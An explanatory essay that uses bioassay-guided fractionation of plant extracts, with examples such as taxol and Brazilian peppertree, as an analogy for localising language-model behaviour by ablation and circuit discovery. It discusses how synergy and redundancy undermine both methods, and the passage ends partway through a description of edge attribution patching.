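# Bioassay-guided fractionation as a model for localising model behaviour by ablation, and where synergistic mixtures defeat it

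## Plant extracts, neural networks and the search for the active part

Chemists use bioassay-guided fractionation to find the compound behind a plant's biological effect, such as its leaves' ability to stop bacteria growing. They split an extract of the plant into portions, test each one, and split the active portion again, repeating the process until they have a single pure compound. They found the cancer drug taxol this way. Ablation is a procedure from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining the computations inside them. A researcher disables one part of a network and judges how much a behaviour depended on that part from how the behaviour changes.

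Chemists studying a plant extract and researchers studying a neural network both see an effect produced by something with hundreds or thousands of parts, and a list of the parts does not show which ones are responsible. The comparison between fractionation and ablation is an analogy, not a finding of either field, so each step of it needs its own check. The check is worth making because chemists know from experience that fractionation often fails. One reason is that some effects need several compounds at once, and something similar may be true of the parts of a network.

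### Extracts, fractions and potency

An extract is the mixture of compounds that a solvent draws out of a plant or other organism. For example, a chemist can make a hexane extract by soaking dried leaves in hexane, filtering them out and evaporating the liquid. Methanol would draw a different mixture from the same leaves. An extract may contain hundreds or even thousands of compounds in very unequal amounts, according to Caesar and Cech's (2019) review of how compounds in natural mixtures affect one another. Chemists separate an extract into portions called fractions, often by washing it through a column of material that holds some compounds back longer than others, and early fractions are still mixtures.

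A bioassay measures a biological effect of a sample. The test system can be anything from isolated cells to animals or human subjects (*Ethnopharmacological Survey of Plants Used in the Traditional Treatment of Gastrointestinal Pain*), but many assays use bacteria growing in the small wells of a plastic plate. The result is usually a concentration, commonly the IC50, which halves growth, or the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest that stops visible or nearly all growth. A lower IC50 or MIC means a more potent sample.

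The procedure in *Antibacterial and antibiofilm effects of natural phenolic acids* is a typical way to measure a minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC). The experimenters dilute the sample by half from one well to the next, add the same number of bacteria to each, wait 24 hours, and find the lowest concentration with no visible growth. MIC values therefore go up or down by factors of two, and a twofold difference between two samples means little.

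Pineapple sage makes a good small example. Bitchagno, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Secoisopimaranes from Salvia elegans Vahl leaves as antibacterial agents against Staphylococcus aureus*, found that the hexane extract of its leaves had an MIC of 62.5 micrograms per millilitre against that bacterium. They separated the extract into six fractions. One of them, H3, had an MIC of 15.6, another had 250, and the other four did nothing even at 1,000. From H3 they purified a compound whose MIC was again 15.6. (Their "MIC" is closer to an IC50, since they took the weakest dilution that cut growth by about half.)

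Dilution is enough to explain why the extract was four times weaker than the fraction H3. The weights in the paper put H3 at about a fifth of the extract, if all of the extract went through the column. The extract worked at 62.5 micrograms per millilitre, which would contain roughly 12 micrograms of H3, and H3 by itself worked at 15.6. Those two amounts of H3 agree within the assay's twofold steps, so H3 accounts for the activity of the whole extract, which made the active part easy to trace. Dilution also makes crude extracts seem weak beside pure drugs. In *The biological screening of aromatic medicinal plant extracts*, the best extract had an MIC of 15.6 and the pure antibiotic vancomycin 3.1.

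### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a transformer as a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from the subject of a sentence to where its verb will go. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, simple units that each produce one number.

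What ties the layers together is a running sum, which the field calls the residual stream. For each position in the text the model holds a long list of numbers. The list starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every head and every MLP block takes the current list as its input, computes something from it, and adds its output back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the final list is

final sum = token encoding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

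and the model computes its logits from that.

The terms in the formula are not independent, so interpreting the network takes more than finding the largest one. Each component computes its output from the sum as it stands when its turn comes, so disabling an early head changes what later heads and blocks add. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make this point against any method that assumes a head matters equally whatever the other heads are doing. This dependence can let components act jointly even though their outputs are simply added.

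A component is a part of a network that a researcher can disable separately, and the researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models of roughly two to four billion parameters, which is small by present standards. These models had between 234 and 1,188 components if each attention head and whole MLP block counts as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each neuron does. A plant extract contains about as many compounds as the first count, and far fewer than the second.

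### Ablation and the behaviour score

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. Researchers use three replacement values.

- **Zero.** The component adds nothing to the running sum.
- **An average.** The component adds its mean output over a collection of texts.
- **Its value on another input.** The component adds what it would have added on a different text, often one altered so that the right answer changes.

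Zero is the most questionable of the three values. A head's output may never come near zero in normal operation, so zeroing it can give later components a running sum unlike any that arises from real text. Any resulting damage may have little to do with the head's job. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours the other two values for this reason, but notes that they remove only the information that varies across the texts in the collection. If every text is an English sentence that stops just before its verb, replacing a head's output with its average removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural but keeps whatever the head contributes to English sentences in general.

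Researchers do not fully agree even on this. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) rejects both averages and zeros as too far from anything the model really produces, and uses only values from other inputs. The analogy with chemistry is loose here, because zero is a natural value for the amount of a compound in a flask, and a chemist who removes the compound does not have to choose a replacement.

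The behaviour score is the number that measures how strongly the network shows the behaviour under study. It plays the part of the bioassay, except that here a higher number means a stronger effect. The verb study used a common kind of score, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Take some invented numbers. After "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a logit of 14 and "is" a logit of 11, so the score is 3. A researcher ablates one head and the score drops to 1. The effect of that head is the difference:

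effect = score of the intact network − score with the component ablated = 3 − 1 = 2

In practice researchers average this over many sentences, because a head that matters for one may be idle in the next.

### Taking one part alone, or taking one part away

Researchers who can divide a whole into parts can test a part's role in an effect in two ways. In the isolation test, they remove everything except that part. If the effect remains, the part is sufficient for it. In the removal test, they remove only that part. If the effect disappears, the part is necessary for it.

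A chemist who puts a fraction into a bioassay is running an isolation test. An interpretability researcher who ablates one head is running a removal test, and Kadem and Zheng observe that most ablation work has been of this kind. Both tests are possible in a network, though, and Barez and colleagues turn each into a proportion of the intact network's score:

necessity = 1 − (score with the part ablated ÷ intact score)

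sufficiency = score with everything except the part ablated ÷ intact score

The head in the invented example has a necessity of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, but this doesn't determine its sufficiency. If the researcher ablated everything else and the score was 0.3, the head's sufficiency would be 0.1. It would then look important when tested for necessity but nearly useless when tested for sufficiency.

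### Parts that act together

The two tests' results differ most when parts overlap in what they do or depend on each other. *Greater than the parts*, a review of ways to divide up information, illustrates both cases with a pair of eyes.

A person who closes either eye still sees colour. This is an example of redundancy, in which several parts can each produce the effect, so losing one changes little. Removing one eye at a time to test its role would suggest that neither eye matters for colour vision.

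Stereoscopic depth, by contrast, comes from combining the two views. Here the isolation test misleads, because each eye scores nothing on its own. This is an example of synergy, in which parts together have a greater effect than one would expect from the parts separately. Working out what "one would expect" requires a formal model of parts that do not interact, and chemists have more than one. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) use the word in another technical sense in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They call attention heads synergistic based on the information in their recorded activity, rather than on how a behaviour score responds when a researcher ablates them.

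Redundancy and synergy both cause problems for fractionation, but synergy is the more fundamental one because fractionation relies on testing parts in isolation. Does a search that keeps the most active part at every step still work when no part is active alone?

Suppose an extract stops bacteria because it contains compounds A and B, neither of which does anything alone. If the column sends A into the second fraction and B into the fifth, every fraction tests as inactive and the chemist has no active fraction to pursue. If A and B end up in the same fraction, the search continues until a later step separates them, and the resulting fractions are all inactive.

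Caesar and Cech report that chemists very often see activity vanish like this. *Analysis of additivity and synergism in the anti-plasmodial effect of purified compounds* adds that many promising antimalarial extracts are not pursued further because of this loss. Synergy is only one explanation, since a compound can also decompose during the work or stick permanently to the column.

*Phytochemical Background Mediates Effects of Pyrrolizidine Alkaloids on Western Flower Thrips* reports that a methanol extract of *Jacobaea* leaves killed western flower thrips, an insect pest, but lost most of its activity when it was fractionated. The activity came back when the experimenters mixed the fractions again in their original proportions, so the loss was not due to a compound breaking down or staying on the column.

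The evidence is usually less clear. In *Phytochemical Investigation of Rhus typhina Drupes*, Frissard, Piochon and colleagues (2026) studied the fruit of the staghorn sumac, and their search began well. The extract had an IC50 of 12 micrograms per millilitre against the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. After the first split, one fraction was more potent, at 7.7, and the other much weaker, at 127. They then isolated eighteen compounds and had enough of six to test, but none of the six had any measurable effect on *E. coli*. The compounds may work only in combination, one of the other twelve may be responsible, or the pure compounds may have dissolved badly. The pure compounds were also tested in a different assay from the extract and its fractions. Frissard and colleagues leave all of these possibilities open, and say that testing the compounds in combination would be the way to look for synergy.

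Ablating a neural network avoids some of the difficulties of fractionating a plant extract. Ablation destroys nothing, so a researcher can restore a component exactly and test it again in any combination with others. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 1,188 components form about 705,000 pairs, before counting larger groups.

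## How bioassay-guided fractionation narrows an extract to one compound

Most searches take more rounds than the one on pineapple sage. A chemist normally needs three or four rounds of separation to get a compound more than 95% pure, according to *Antibacterial Discovery and Development*, a review of how researchers find antibiotics in microbes.

### Choosing an assay and a solvent

The choice of assay comes first, because it determines which compound the search can find. An extract might contain both an antibiotic and a sedative, and a chemist who tests for bacterial growth will find only the antibiotic. Kellogg and Cech (2020), in *Uncovering Bioactive Natural Products Via Biochemometric Methodologies*, recommend a relevant, robust assay whose results carry over to whole organisms. They note that some advertised benefits of herbal products, such as healthy joints, are hard to test on cells.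 The assay must also be quick and use little material, since a search can involve dozens of portions, some weighing only a milligram or two.

Small details of an assay can determine whether a compound looks active. In *Pentagalloyl glucose from Schinus terebinthifolia inhibits growth of carbapenem-resistant Acinetobacter baumannii*, Dettweiler, Marquez and colleagues (2020) tested a plant compound, pentagalloyl glucose, on a bacterium that causes hospital infections. Against one strain, it halved growth at 8 micrograms per millilitre, but a 90% reduction took 256. A chemist who used the 90% threshold would have thought it a weak antibiotic. The compound appears to work by binding iron, and when they added iron to the culture of another strain, the concentration needed to halve growth rose from 8 to more than 256 micrograms per millilitre.

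Chemists next choose a solvent. Polar molecules, in which electric charge is unevenly spread, dissolve well in water and alcohols, while fats and waxes dissolve in hexane. Chemists can treat the same plant with several solvents of increasing polarity and continue with whichever extract is active, as Salvi, Linciano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cyclic Peptides as Modulators of Protein–Protein Interactions*. Or they can start with a solvent that extracts a wide range of compounds, such as ethanol, and separate them later.

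Before starting a long separation, chemists check whether a known compound already explains the activity, a step called dereplication. This saves a lot of work, since *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* estimates that isolating and identifying one active compound takes about three months and $50,000. Chemists commonly run the extract through an instrument that separates the compounds and measures their molecular masses, then look for matches in a database. If a match explains the effect, a chemist who wants a new drug can drop the extract. *Antibacterial Discovery and Development* describes repeating the check on the active fractions in every round.

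Fractionation needs this separate check because it tracks activity without regard to structure and can easily lead to a compound that somebody has already described (*Modern Approaches in the Discovery and Development of Plant-Based Natural Products*). *Ultra-Micro-Scale-Fractionation (UMSF) as a Powerful Tool for Bioactive Molecules Discovery* lists frequent rediscovery among the reasons for the method's gradual decline in recent decades, along with solvent waste and the need for kilograms of starting material.

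### Splitting, testing and splitting again

The first split is usually a partition between two liquids that do not mix, such as water and ethyl acetate (*Understanding glycaemic control and current approaches for screening antidiabetic natural products*). The chemist shakes the extract with both liquids and lets them settle into layers. Each compound ends up mostly in the liquid that dissolves it better. A further hexane wash can remove fats. Partition is crude, but it works on large amounts and removes a lot of inactive material early.

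The chemist then evaporates the liquids, weighs what is left of each portion, and tests each one at a range of concentrations. The chemist separates the most active portion further and usually stores the others. The stored portions' results are still useful because they show whether the activity is in one portion or several.

From here on, chemists separate the compounds by chromatography. A column of silica holds back polar compounds, so the less polar ones come out first. For later rounds, chemists often use high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which pumps the sample through a finely packed column. The packing commonly holds back the less polar compounds instead. Changing the type of column helps because two compounds that travel together through one may separate on another. The chemist also has to consider whether the compounds are stable enough for the technique.

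The chemist also has to decide how to divide what leaves the column into fractions. One option is to collect a new fraction at fixed intervals, and another is to collect only the large peaks that a detector registers as compounds leave the column. Collecting only large peaks requires far fewer assays, but Weller (2012), in *A Unifying Review of Bioassay-Guided Fractionation, Effect-Directed Analysis and Related Techniques*, warns that it may miss the most interesting compounds, because a potent compound can give a small peak.

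Weller describes a rule from enzyme purification, which is to repeat the separation until the activity per unit of weight stays roughly constant. He adds that a constant value does not prove purity, since what remains may be a mixture that no available method can separate. Chemists therefore check purity with instruments, and use some of the same instruments to work out the structure. Mass spectrometry gives the mass of the molecule, which narrows down its formula. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows how the atoms connect. If the compound forms good crystals, X-rays can show the position of every atom. As a last check, the chemist can compare the isolated compound with a pure sample from another source.

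### The isolation of taxol

Taxol came from a programme in which the US National Cancer Institute screened 114,000 plant specimens between 1960 and 1981, as Cech and Oberlies (2023) recount in *From plant to cancer drug*. In August 1962 the botanist Arthur Barclay collected samples of Pacific yew in Washington State, and an extract of the bark killed human cancer cells in culture. Other laboratories declined to work on it because they reasoned that anything so toxic to cultured cells would probably poison healthy ones too.

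Monroe Wall, a chemist at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina, asked for it. He and his colleague Mansukh Wani had worked on another toxic tree extract, the source of the cancer drug camptothecin, and had noticed that toxicity to these cells correlated with activity against leukaemia in live mice.

Accounts differ on how well the crude yew extract worked in mice with leukaemia. Cech and Oberlies describe it as inactive at first, and the American Chemical Society's *Discovery of Camptothecin and Taxol* calls the results mixed. Wani and Horwitz, in *Nature as a Remarkable Chemist*, report modest activity in one leukaemia test and high activity in another. Cech and Oberlies say that fractions of the extract worked in animals, and recommend that screening programmes test fractions as well as crude extracts.

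Wani and Horwitz describe the procedure that the team settled on after several unsuccessful attempts. The chemists extracted 12 kilograms of air-dried stem and bark with ethanol, evaporated the ethanol, and partitioned the residue between water and chloroform. They then put the material through a long series of countercurrent distributions, the last of which used 400 tubes.

Countercurrent distribution is a partition repeated many times. Each tube in a row holds two liquids that do not mix. The operator shakes the tubes, lets the layers settle, and moves every upper layer one tube along, onto a different lower layer. Compounds that prefer the upper layer travel further. Suppose each shake leaves 50% of compound A and 60% of compound B in the upper layer. After 10 moves, A is centred 5 tubes along and B 6 tubes along, but each has a standard deviation of about 1.6 tubes, so they overlap heavily.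 After 400 moves, the centres are 200 and 240 tubes along and the standard deviations are only about 10, so the operator can collect A and B almost separately. The distance between the centres grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number, so a long row of tubes can separate compounds that a single partition barely distinguishes.

The team isolated about half a gram of taxol, roughly 0.004% of the starting weight. The work took a year and a half, and the crystals were ready in September 1966.

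At every step, the experimenters ran a bioassay by giving the material to rats with a solid tumour called Walker-256 and comparing the average weight of their tumours with that in untreated rats. As the material became purer, it inhibited the tumours more, and at lower doses. According to Wani and Horwitz, countercurrent distribution was mild enough that the active compound was neither lost nor altered.

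The team did not work out taxol's structure until 1971. Taxol did not give crystals suitable for X-ray analysis, so Wani broke the molecule into two main pieces, and the team determined the structure of each from crystals of its derivatives. They had agreed on how the pieces fitted together and were ready to publish when Wani spent five weeks trying and failing to make one more derivative. He realised that the reaction could not work because the smaller piece was attached at the position he was trying to change, which is where the published structure places it.

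### Why potency should rise

Potency rises during a successful search because the chemist is throwing away inactive material. If one compound does all the work and the rest of the mixture is inert, then

IC50 of the mixture = IC50 of the pure compound ÷ the compound's share of the weight

If the only active compound in an extract has an IC50 of 2 and makes up 5% of it, the extract has an IC50 of 40. A fraction that is 20% compound has an IC50 of 10. The doses in the taxol search should have fallen for the same reason. The search reduced 12 kilograms of dried bark to half a gram of taxol, about 1/24,000 of the mass, so if taxol accounted for all the bark's activity, an equally effective dose of the pure compound would have been about 1/24,000 of the dose of dried bark.

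If no portion is more potent than the material it came from, the separation may have destroyed the activity or split up compounds that act together. The activity may also be spread over several portions, or the material may have had little inactive matter left to remove.

Potency also says nothing about quantity. A portion can be very potent and yet contain only a trace of what made the extract work. To find out how much of the activity a portion accounts for, a chemist can combine its potency with its weight:

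share of activity = share of weight × (IC50 of the extract ÷ IC50 of the portion)

For the pineapple sage fraction H3, this gives 0.2 × 4, or roughly 80%.

### Brazilian peppertree: potency rises, then stops

*Quantifying synergy in the bioassay-guided fractionation of natural product extracts* (Dettweiler, Marquez and colleagues, 2020) reports the weight and IC50 of every portion in a search for active compounds in the leaves of Brazilian peppertree, *Schinus terebinthifolia*. The leaf extract came from a screen of 1,496 extracts against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, the hospital bacterium mentioned above. Only 25 extracts cut the bacterium's growth by more than 80% at 256 micrograms per millilitre.

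The team soaked the ground leaves in 80% ethanol and got an extract with an IC50 of 64. They partitioned it between hexane, ethyl acetate, butanol and water. The ethyl acetate portion had an IC50 of 32, the butanol portion 128 and the water portion 256, while the hexane portion had no measurable effect. They ran the ethyl acetate portion through a silica column and collected nine fractions. The eighth had an IC50 of 8, and none of the others was below 64.

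Up to this point the search had followed the standard pattern, with potency rising eightfold in two rounds. The team then split the eighth fraction by HPLC, and the best subfraction again had an IC50 of 8. They split that subfraction using a different solvent, and three of the fourteen new portions had an IC50 of 8. They singled out one of the three, which was also the largest, at 25 milligrams.

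| Material | Share of the extract's weight | IC50 (micrograms per millilitre) | Share of the extract's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude extract | 100% | 64 | 100% |
| Ethyl acetate portion | 37% | 32 | 74% |
| Eighth column fraction | 17% | 8 | over 100% |
| Best subfraction | 3.6% | 8 | 29% |
| Final portion | 1.4% | 8 | 11% |

(The assay's twofold steps make a share above 100% possible.)

Potency did not improve after the eighth column fraction, so by Weller's rule the search could have ended there, but that fraction was still a mixture. The final portion was a pure compound, which NMR and mass spectrometry identified as pentagalloyl glucose. A purchased sample inhibited *Acinetobacter baumannii* just as well. Chemists already knew the compound, but Dettweiler and colleagues believed they were the first to test it on this bacterium.

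The search therefore reached a pure active compound, but that compound accounts for only about a ninth of the extract's activity. The most likely explanation for the stall is that the eighth fraction contained several compounds of similar potency, since separating equally potent compounds does not make any of them more potent. The other subfractions fit this explanation. Six of them had an IC50 of 16, one dilution step worse than the best subfraction, and together they carried about 43% of the extract's activity, against 29% for the subfraction that the team followed. Dettweiler and colleagues also combined the shares into an index for the whole extract and found no synergy, though they did find it in the other plant they studied, hairy pinweed.

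### What the method takes for granted

In the peppertree search, the activity was spread across more than a few compounds. In such cases the procedure still leads to an active compound, and the chemist may mistake it for the whole explanation unless somebody has kept track of the weights.

The method also assumes that the activity survives separation. Activity can be lost through the separation of synergistic compounds, decomposition or binding to the column. Volatile compounds can also evaporate with the solvent, as Weller notes, and others stick to the walls of plastic or glass containers. The taxol team chose a gentle technique to guard against this kind of loss.

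The activity has to stay above the detection limit in every round. Fractionation usually concentrates an active compound, but it can also spread a weakly active one across neighbouring fractions until none shows detectable activity. *Identification of Emerging Organic Pollutants in Aquatic Environments Under the Omics-Based Framework* describes this dilution as a risk when environmental chemists use the same approach to find toxic substances in water.

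A chemist who follows one portion at a time assumes that a portion's effect on its own is a good guide to its role in the extract. Weller recommends separating all the compounds completely to avoid the unpredictable effects of mixtures. This makes each result easier to interpret, but the chemist will miss compounds that work only in combination with others. To look for such compounds, some chemists have changed the procedure to test fractions together with a compound they already know to be active.

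Even when all four assumptions hold, the method favours abundant compounds, as both Kellogg and Cech and Salvi and colleagues report. By the formula for the IC50 of a mixture, a compound can make an extract register as active on its own only if its IC50, divided by its share of the extract's weight, is below the highest concentration in the assay. A compound that is ten times rarer therefore has to be ten times more potent to be detected. For pentagalloyl glucose, 8 divided by 1.4% is about 580 micrograms per millilitre, more than twice the highest concentration that the peppertree team tested. The amount they isolated could not have made the extract register as active without the other active compounds. Rare compounds are also harder to collect in the quantities needed for further assays and structural work.

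This is a serious limitation, because many active plant compounds are rare. *Nature meets machine*, a review of artificial intelligence in natural product research, gives the usual range as micrograms to a few milligrams per gram of plant. Taxol was near the bottom of that range, at about 42 micrograms per gram of dried stem and bark, but it was still found because it is extremely potent. Wani and Horwitz report that 0.000035 micrograms per millilitre halves the growth of the cultured cancer cells. At that potency, less than one microgram of dried bark contains enough taxol to halve growth in a millilitre of culture.

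## Running the same search on a neural network

Interpretability researchers search a network in much the same way. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe a workflow that several earlier studies had followed. The researcher picks a behaviour and a way to measure it, decides how to divide the network into parts, and then repeatedly replaces the outputs of parts to find which ones the behaviour does not depend on. The remaining parts form a circuit, a subset of the network responsible for the behaviour.

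Conmy and colleagues do not mention chemistry, but each step has a rough counterpart there.

| In an extract | In a network | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Bioassay | Prompts and a behaviour score | Which behaviour, and which number measures it |
| Fractions | Layers, then heads, then neurons | How finely to divide the network |
| Separation | Replacing a part's output | Zero, an average, or the value on another input |
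| Purity check | Stopping rule | How much loss of the score to accept |

### Choosing a behaviour and the parts to test

Conmy and colleagues recommend choosing a clearly defined behaviour, since a vague one involves several mechanisms. One of their examples is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The score is the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus what it gives to the rest.

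The model must also be able to do the task. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing search methods, GPT-2 Small got 92% of the answers right in a task about names and none right in addition. Searching GPT-2 Small for an addition mechanism would be like fractionating an inactive extract.

Several scores can measure the effect of an ablation. The difference between two logits measures only the model's preference between those two outputs. The KL divergence measures how far the model's whole probability distribution has moved from the original, so it also includes changes to words unrelated to the task. Accuracy is easy to interpret but doesn't reflect changes too small to alter an answer. Conmy and colleagues found that no score was best for every task.

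The next choice is the size of the parts. Starting with whole layers takes few tests, only 32 for a model with 32 layers, but it may not narrow the search. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied an 18-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They ran it on altered data and restored the running sum after one layer to its value on the original data. This recovered about 100% of the original prediction at every layer, so the results did not distinguish one layer from another. The running sum includes the output of everything before it, so testing each layer's own output might have worked better. Tests of single heads did show a difference. On one dataset, ablating the most important head had about five times the effect of ablating any other.

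Attention heads are a common middle-sized unit to ablate. A head often mixes unrelated functions, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out, while some neurons respond to one specific feature. This is a reason to ablate individual neurons instead, but there are many more of them to test. That paper's method searches blocks, heads and neurons together, so it doesn't need to choose one size.

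### Replacing outputs, and knowing when to stop

Zero is the simplest replacement value, and it needs no second set of texts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual average output. But when Conmy and colleagues tested their method on tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and did poorly with values from other inputs.

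Averaging over a set of texts keeps whatever those texts have in common. Wang and colleagues were studying how GPT-2 Small handles a repeated name, so they averaged over sentences with the same grammar but no repeated name.

A value from another input is more realistic, but Mueller and colleagues stress that the choice of that input largely determines what the search tests. If the other input has a random name in place of the original one, the search finds what makes the model rank the right name above a random one, which may differ from what makes it produce a name at all.

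None of these replacements removes a fixed amount of signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them all on one scale, where +1 is a neuron's original signal, 0 is no signal about the answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Zeros and averages fall at different points for different prompts. Unlike a chemist, who chooses the dose, a researcher who sets a neuron to zero gets a dose that depends on the prompt.

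The search also needs a point at which to stop. Mueller and colleagues measure how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves with a quantity called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (intact score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the intact model scores 3, a circuit scores 2, and ablating everything gives −1. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3/4. Ablating everything can give a negative score because the replacement values come from an input with the opposite answer and push the model towards that answer.

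Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that comparisons between methods do not depend on one arbitrary cut-off. A researcher could also plot faithfulness against circuit size and choose the smallest circuit beyond which faithfulness hardly rises. This would resemble Weller's rule for enzymes, which is to stop purifying when the activity per unit of weight levels off. A level curve does not prove that every part still in the circuit is needed, and Weller's rule has a similar weakness.

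### Ten rounds instead of 1,024 runs

The search is very fast in the ideal case, where one head is wholly responsible for a behaviour. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, testing the heads one at a time takes 1,024 runs, where a run is one pass of the whole set of prompts through the model.

The alternative is to ablate 512 heads together. If the behaviour disappears, the responsible head is among them; otherwise, it is among the other 512. The researcher then splits the half that contains the head and repeats the test. The number of candidates falls from 1,024 to 512, 256 and so on down to 1, which takes ten rounds because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Halving saves more tests as the number of parts grows. For 350,208 neurons, the largest count that Li and Subramani give, it would take 19 rounds.

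Chemists cannot do quite this, because the column decides which compounds end up together. A researcher can put any heads in any group.

Halving rarely works this well in practice, because a model that has lost half its heads may be unable to do anything. If ablating either half removes the behaviour, the researcher still doesn't know where the responsible head is. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with MLP blocks. GPT-2 Small still did their task well when they ablated any single block after the first, but it failed completely when they ablated all of those blocks together. The blocks may share some job that the task requires, or removing nearly all of a transformer's MLPs may simply stop it from working at all.

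Chemists have the same difficulty with poisons. A fraction that kills bacteria may kill every other kind of cell too, so a chemist looking for a medicine also tests it on healthy human cells. The counterpart in a network is a control behaviour, one that should survive if the ablation has hit only the target. Barez and colleagues turn this into a number:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ sum of the effects on the target and the control behaviours

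Each effect is the absolute change in a score. In an invented example, ablating half the heads lowers the target score by 3 and three control scores by 3, 2 and 4. The specificity is 3/12, or 0.25, the value expected if the damage were spread evenly across the four behaviours. Ablating one head lowers the target score by 2 and the control scores by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, for a specificity of about 0.91. Specificity is meaningful only if the scores are on comparable scales.

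Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating a random set of the same size. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used a similar control in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, although they removed pieces of the input rather than components. They gave models photographs and asked them to name the objects and to give the position of one object. The smallest model located the object 35% of the time and named it 58% of the time. Blanking the pieces of the image that covered the object, about 8% of the total, cut these figures to 6% and 19%. Blanking a random 8% left them at 35% and 57%, so the drop came from losing those particular pieces, not from the number removed.

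They also blanked a random 48%, which reduced locating from 35% to 26% but naming only from 58% to 55%. General damage can therefore look specific if the control behaviour is harder to disrupt than the target, so a good control has to be about as easy to disrupt as the target.

Smaller groups also help. With 1,024 heads in 32 groups of 32, finding the right group takes at most 32 runs, and repeatedly halving that group to find the head takes five more, for a total of at most 37. No run ablates more than about 3% of the heads. The calculation still assumes that a single head is responsible.

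### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues carried out one of the best-known searches by hand, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", who receives the drink. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's on average.

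The search worked backwards from the output. Each test replaced one attention head's output with the output that head gave on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the path to a chosen destination. This technique, path patching, separates a head's direct effect on that destination from its effects through other heads.

Only a few heads in the late layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Wang and colleagues then looked for what determines which name these heads copy, and found four earlier heads that steer the copying away from the repeated name. Further heads, before those four, detect the repetition. Two heads near the output made the right answer less likely.

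The search ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the 26-head circuit with its average, the score fell from 3.56 to about 3.1, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They left all the MLPs in place, so this result reflects the heads and MLPs working together. They also checked each circuit head's contribution by removing it together with a suitable group of others, and every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original score.

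The circuit did less well on Wang and colleagues' test for missing parts. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the scores, which should stay close if the circuit contains everything relevant. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class, such as the main copying heads, which backup heads in the circuit then replace. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the scores differed by as much as 3.09, so the circuit does not contain everything relevant.

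The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, which should do no harm, the error rate was 0.4%.

A chemist would call this result an active mixture. The search narrowed 144 heads to 26, but those 26 do different jobs in sequence, and nothing suggests that any one of them could do the task alone.

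### ACDC and its successors

Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work, which Conmy and colleagues set out to automate. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), tests the connections between components. Each connection carries one component's output to another that uses it, so the first component can still influence the rest of the network when that connection is cut.

1. Run the model on altered prompts that do not call for the behaviour, and store every component's output.
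2. Start at the model's output and take one of the connections leading into it. Replace what it carries with the stored value.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, make the replacement permanent. Otherwise restore the connection.
5. Test the other connections into the output in the same way, then move back to earlier components, until none are left.

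The threshold is the stopping rule, and raising it gives a smaller circuit. On the task about the dates of a war, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC is a greedy algorithm, meaning it makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. It tests each connection in a network that already lacks the ones it cut earlier, so the order of testing can affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment. If either of two connections is enough on its own, ACDC cuts one and keeps the other, so it finds only part of what *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls an OR gate. It also tended to miss the heads that work against the right answer in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

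Its other drawback is cost, since it needs a separate run for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = slope of the score with respect to the connection's value × change in that value

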